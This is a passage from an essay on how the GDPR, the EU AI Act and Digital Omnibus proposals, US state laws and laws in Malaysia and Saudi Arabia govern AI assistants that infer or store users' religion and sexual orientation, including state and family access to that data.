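A pending CJEU case concerns a man who left the Catholic Church and asked the Diocese of Ghent to erase him from its baptismal register. The diocese crossed out his details but left them legible. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), Advocate General Laila Medina concluded in October that he may seek erasure, though a Belgian court must consider whether the Church has compelling reasons to keep the entry. Her opinion doesn't bind the CJEU. If the judges agree with her,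 users would have a stronger case against an assistant that keeps disclosing details they have deleted, as ChatGPT did in Jarin and colleagues' tests.

These rights can take years to have any effect. On 2 October 2026, Norway's data protection authority fined the advertising company Xandr 92 million kroner, about €8.6 million, under Articles 6 and 9. When people opened Grindr, their data often passed through Xandr to potentially thousands of other companies. Engadget's *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million* reports that Xandr allegedly assumed Grindr had obtained the users' consent. The infringements ended in April 2020, more than six years before the fine, and a fine can't get the data back from everyone who received it.

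### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changing some of these rules on 19 November 2025, in its *Digital Omnibus* package. A leaked draft would have limited much of Article 9 to data that directly reveals a trait, undoing most of the ruling about the spouse's name. The Commission dropped that limit before publishing the proposal.

It did propose that a record could be personal data for a company that can identify the person but not for one that can't. European Law Blog gives the example of an advertising company that holds a phone's identifier and a record of its visits to a gay bar and a sexual-health clinic. The advertising company may not know the owner's name, but another company might be able to supply it. Under the proposal, the advertising company could argue that the GDPR didn't apply to its records.

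The member states' governments rejected the new definition in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October. The position keeps the existing definition but adds an article on when data with a code in place of a name counts as personal. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says the article reflects an existing CJEU ruling. But Schrems's campaign group noyb argues that identifiers such as user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The article probably matters more for advertisers than for the company that runs an assistant, which usually has the user's email address.

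The Commission also wants a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remains in an AI system or its training data when removing it would take "disproportionate effort". A European Law Blog post warns that companies could collect such data first and then plead that it was too hard to remove. Latvia objected to an exception for a single technology, but the Council kept the exception and, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, added safeguards. The exception would do little to help companies tailor answers, since the Commission's text requires them to prevent any leftover sensitive data from being used to produce answers.

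Another proposed article would make it easier to claim a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. Schrems fears it could legalise personalised advertising without consent. To use data about religion or sexuality, companies should still need an exception to Article 9 as well.

None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. As of 24 November 2026, Parliament had still not adopted the position needed for negotiations with the Council.

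### Why the AI Act's ban doesn't reach text

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to sort people by traits such as religion or sexual orientation. Biometric data comes from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or fingerprint. A company that used Wang and Kosinski's method to label people from their dating photographs would probably break this ban.

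The EU AI Act bans the use of biometric data to infer a person's religion or sexuality, but the ban would not cover an assistant that infers them from the person's words. Writing is a kind of behaviour, so one could argue that writing style is biometric. The European Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, because they treat the way a person types as biometric, but not the content of the text, when explaining the Act's separate rules on detecting emotions. The Act could therefore forbid an assistant to infer that a man is gay from his voice but allow it to infer this from a transcript, although the GDPR would apply to both.

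### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but California's law treats inferences as personal information when a company draws them to build a profile of someone. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see these inferences, including ones the company generated itself. Californians can also tell a company to limit how it uses sensitive information, including information about their religion or sexual orientation. The user has to make that request, whereas in the EU the company needs an exception before it starts using such information.

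Colorado's rules are closer to the EU's. They define "sensitive data inferences", which include guesses about religious beliefs and sexual orientation, and normally require consent for them. For users over 13, a company doesn't need consent if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person and the company doesn't share the inference, uses it for nothing else, and deletes it within 24 hours. This resembles the session-only preferences that supporters of asking have proposed. An assistant could briefly adapt to a user's faith under this exception, but it would need consent to build a lasting profile of it.

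### When the state wants the data

Even in the EU, the GDPR doesn't apply to what state authorities do to safeguard national security, and a separate directive covers police work. In 2025, Hungary passed a law that restricted Pride events and authorised facial recognition to identify people who attended, as European Law Blog notes.

Malaysia bans same-sex acts, and apostasy can be a crime there. Its data protection act treats religious beliefs as sensitive but doesn't list sexual orientation, and it exempts the federal and state governments. The Criminal Procedure Code gives police carrying out a search access to computer data, including any passwords and decryption codes needed to read it. Police investigating a man for having sex with men could use this power to read his chats. The states' Islamic courts handle apostasy and have their own procedures.

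Saudi Arabia's data protection law also classes religious belief as sensitive, but it allows a company to disclose personal data to a public body that needs it for security, to carry out another law or to meet a court's requirements. Apostasy can carry the death penalty there, and this exception could allow a company to disclose a user's apostasy to the authorities.

Whether a government can enforce such a demand depends partly on whether the company has a data centre or staff in the country, since it then has more to lose by refusing. The GDPR lets EU countries enforce a foreign order for personal data only if the order is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. But the GDPR mostly protects people who are in the EU or whose data an EU-based company handles, so a woman in Riyadh who uses an assistant run from California may have no claim under it. She may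 be best protected if the company never stored the guess, because it then has no profile to hand over.

### When the family wants the data

The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, which probably include a man reading his sister's chats and telling their father about them. If he posted a screenshot publicly, he would probably lose this exemption. In 2003 the CJEU refused it to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a public website. Laws against harassment or unauthorised access to a computer might also apply, but to use them the sister would have to report her brother and explain what he had found.

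The GDPR entitles users to a copy of their data, and companies often let them request it from inside their account. Anyone else who can open the account could request the file too. Teenagers have even less control, because parents may have to approve the use of an online service by children under 16, though some countries set the limit as low as 13.

The law can still affect the family indirectly, by regulating the company. The GDPR requires companies to secure personal data and to build protection into their products in proportion to the risk. A regulator could argue that an assistant must require a separate password before showing whoever is typing what it has stored about the account's owner.
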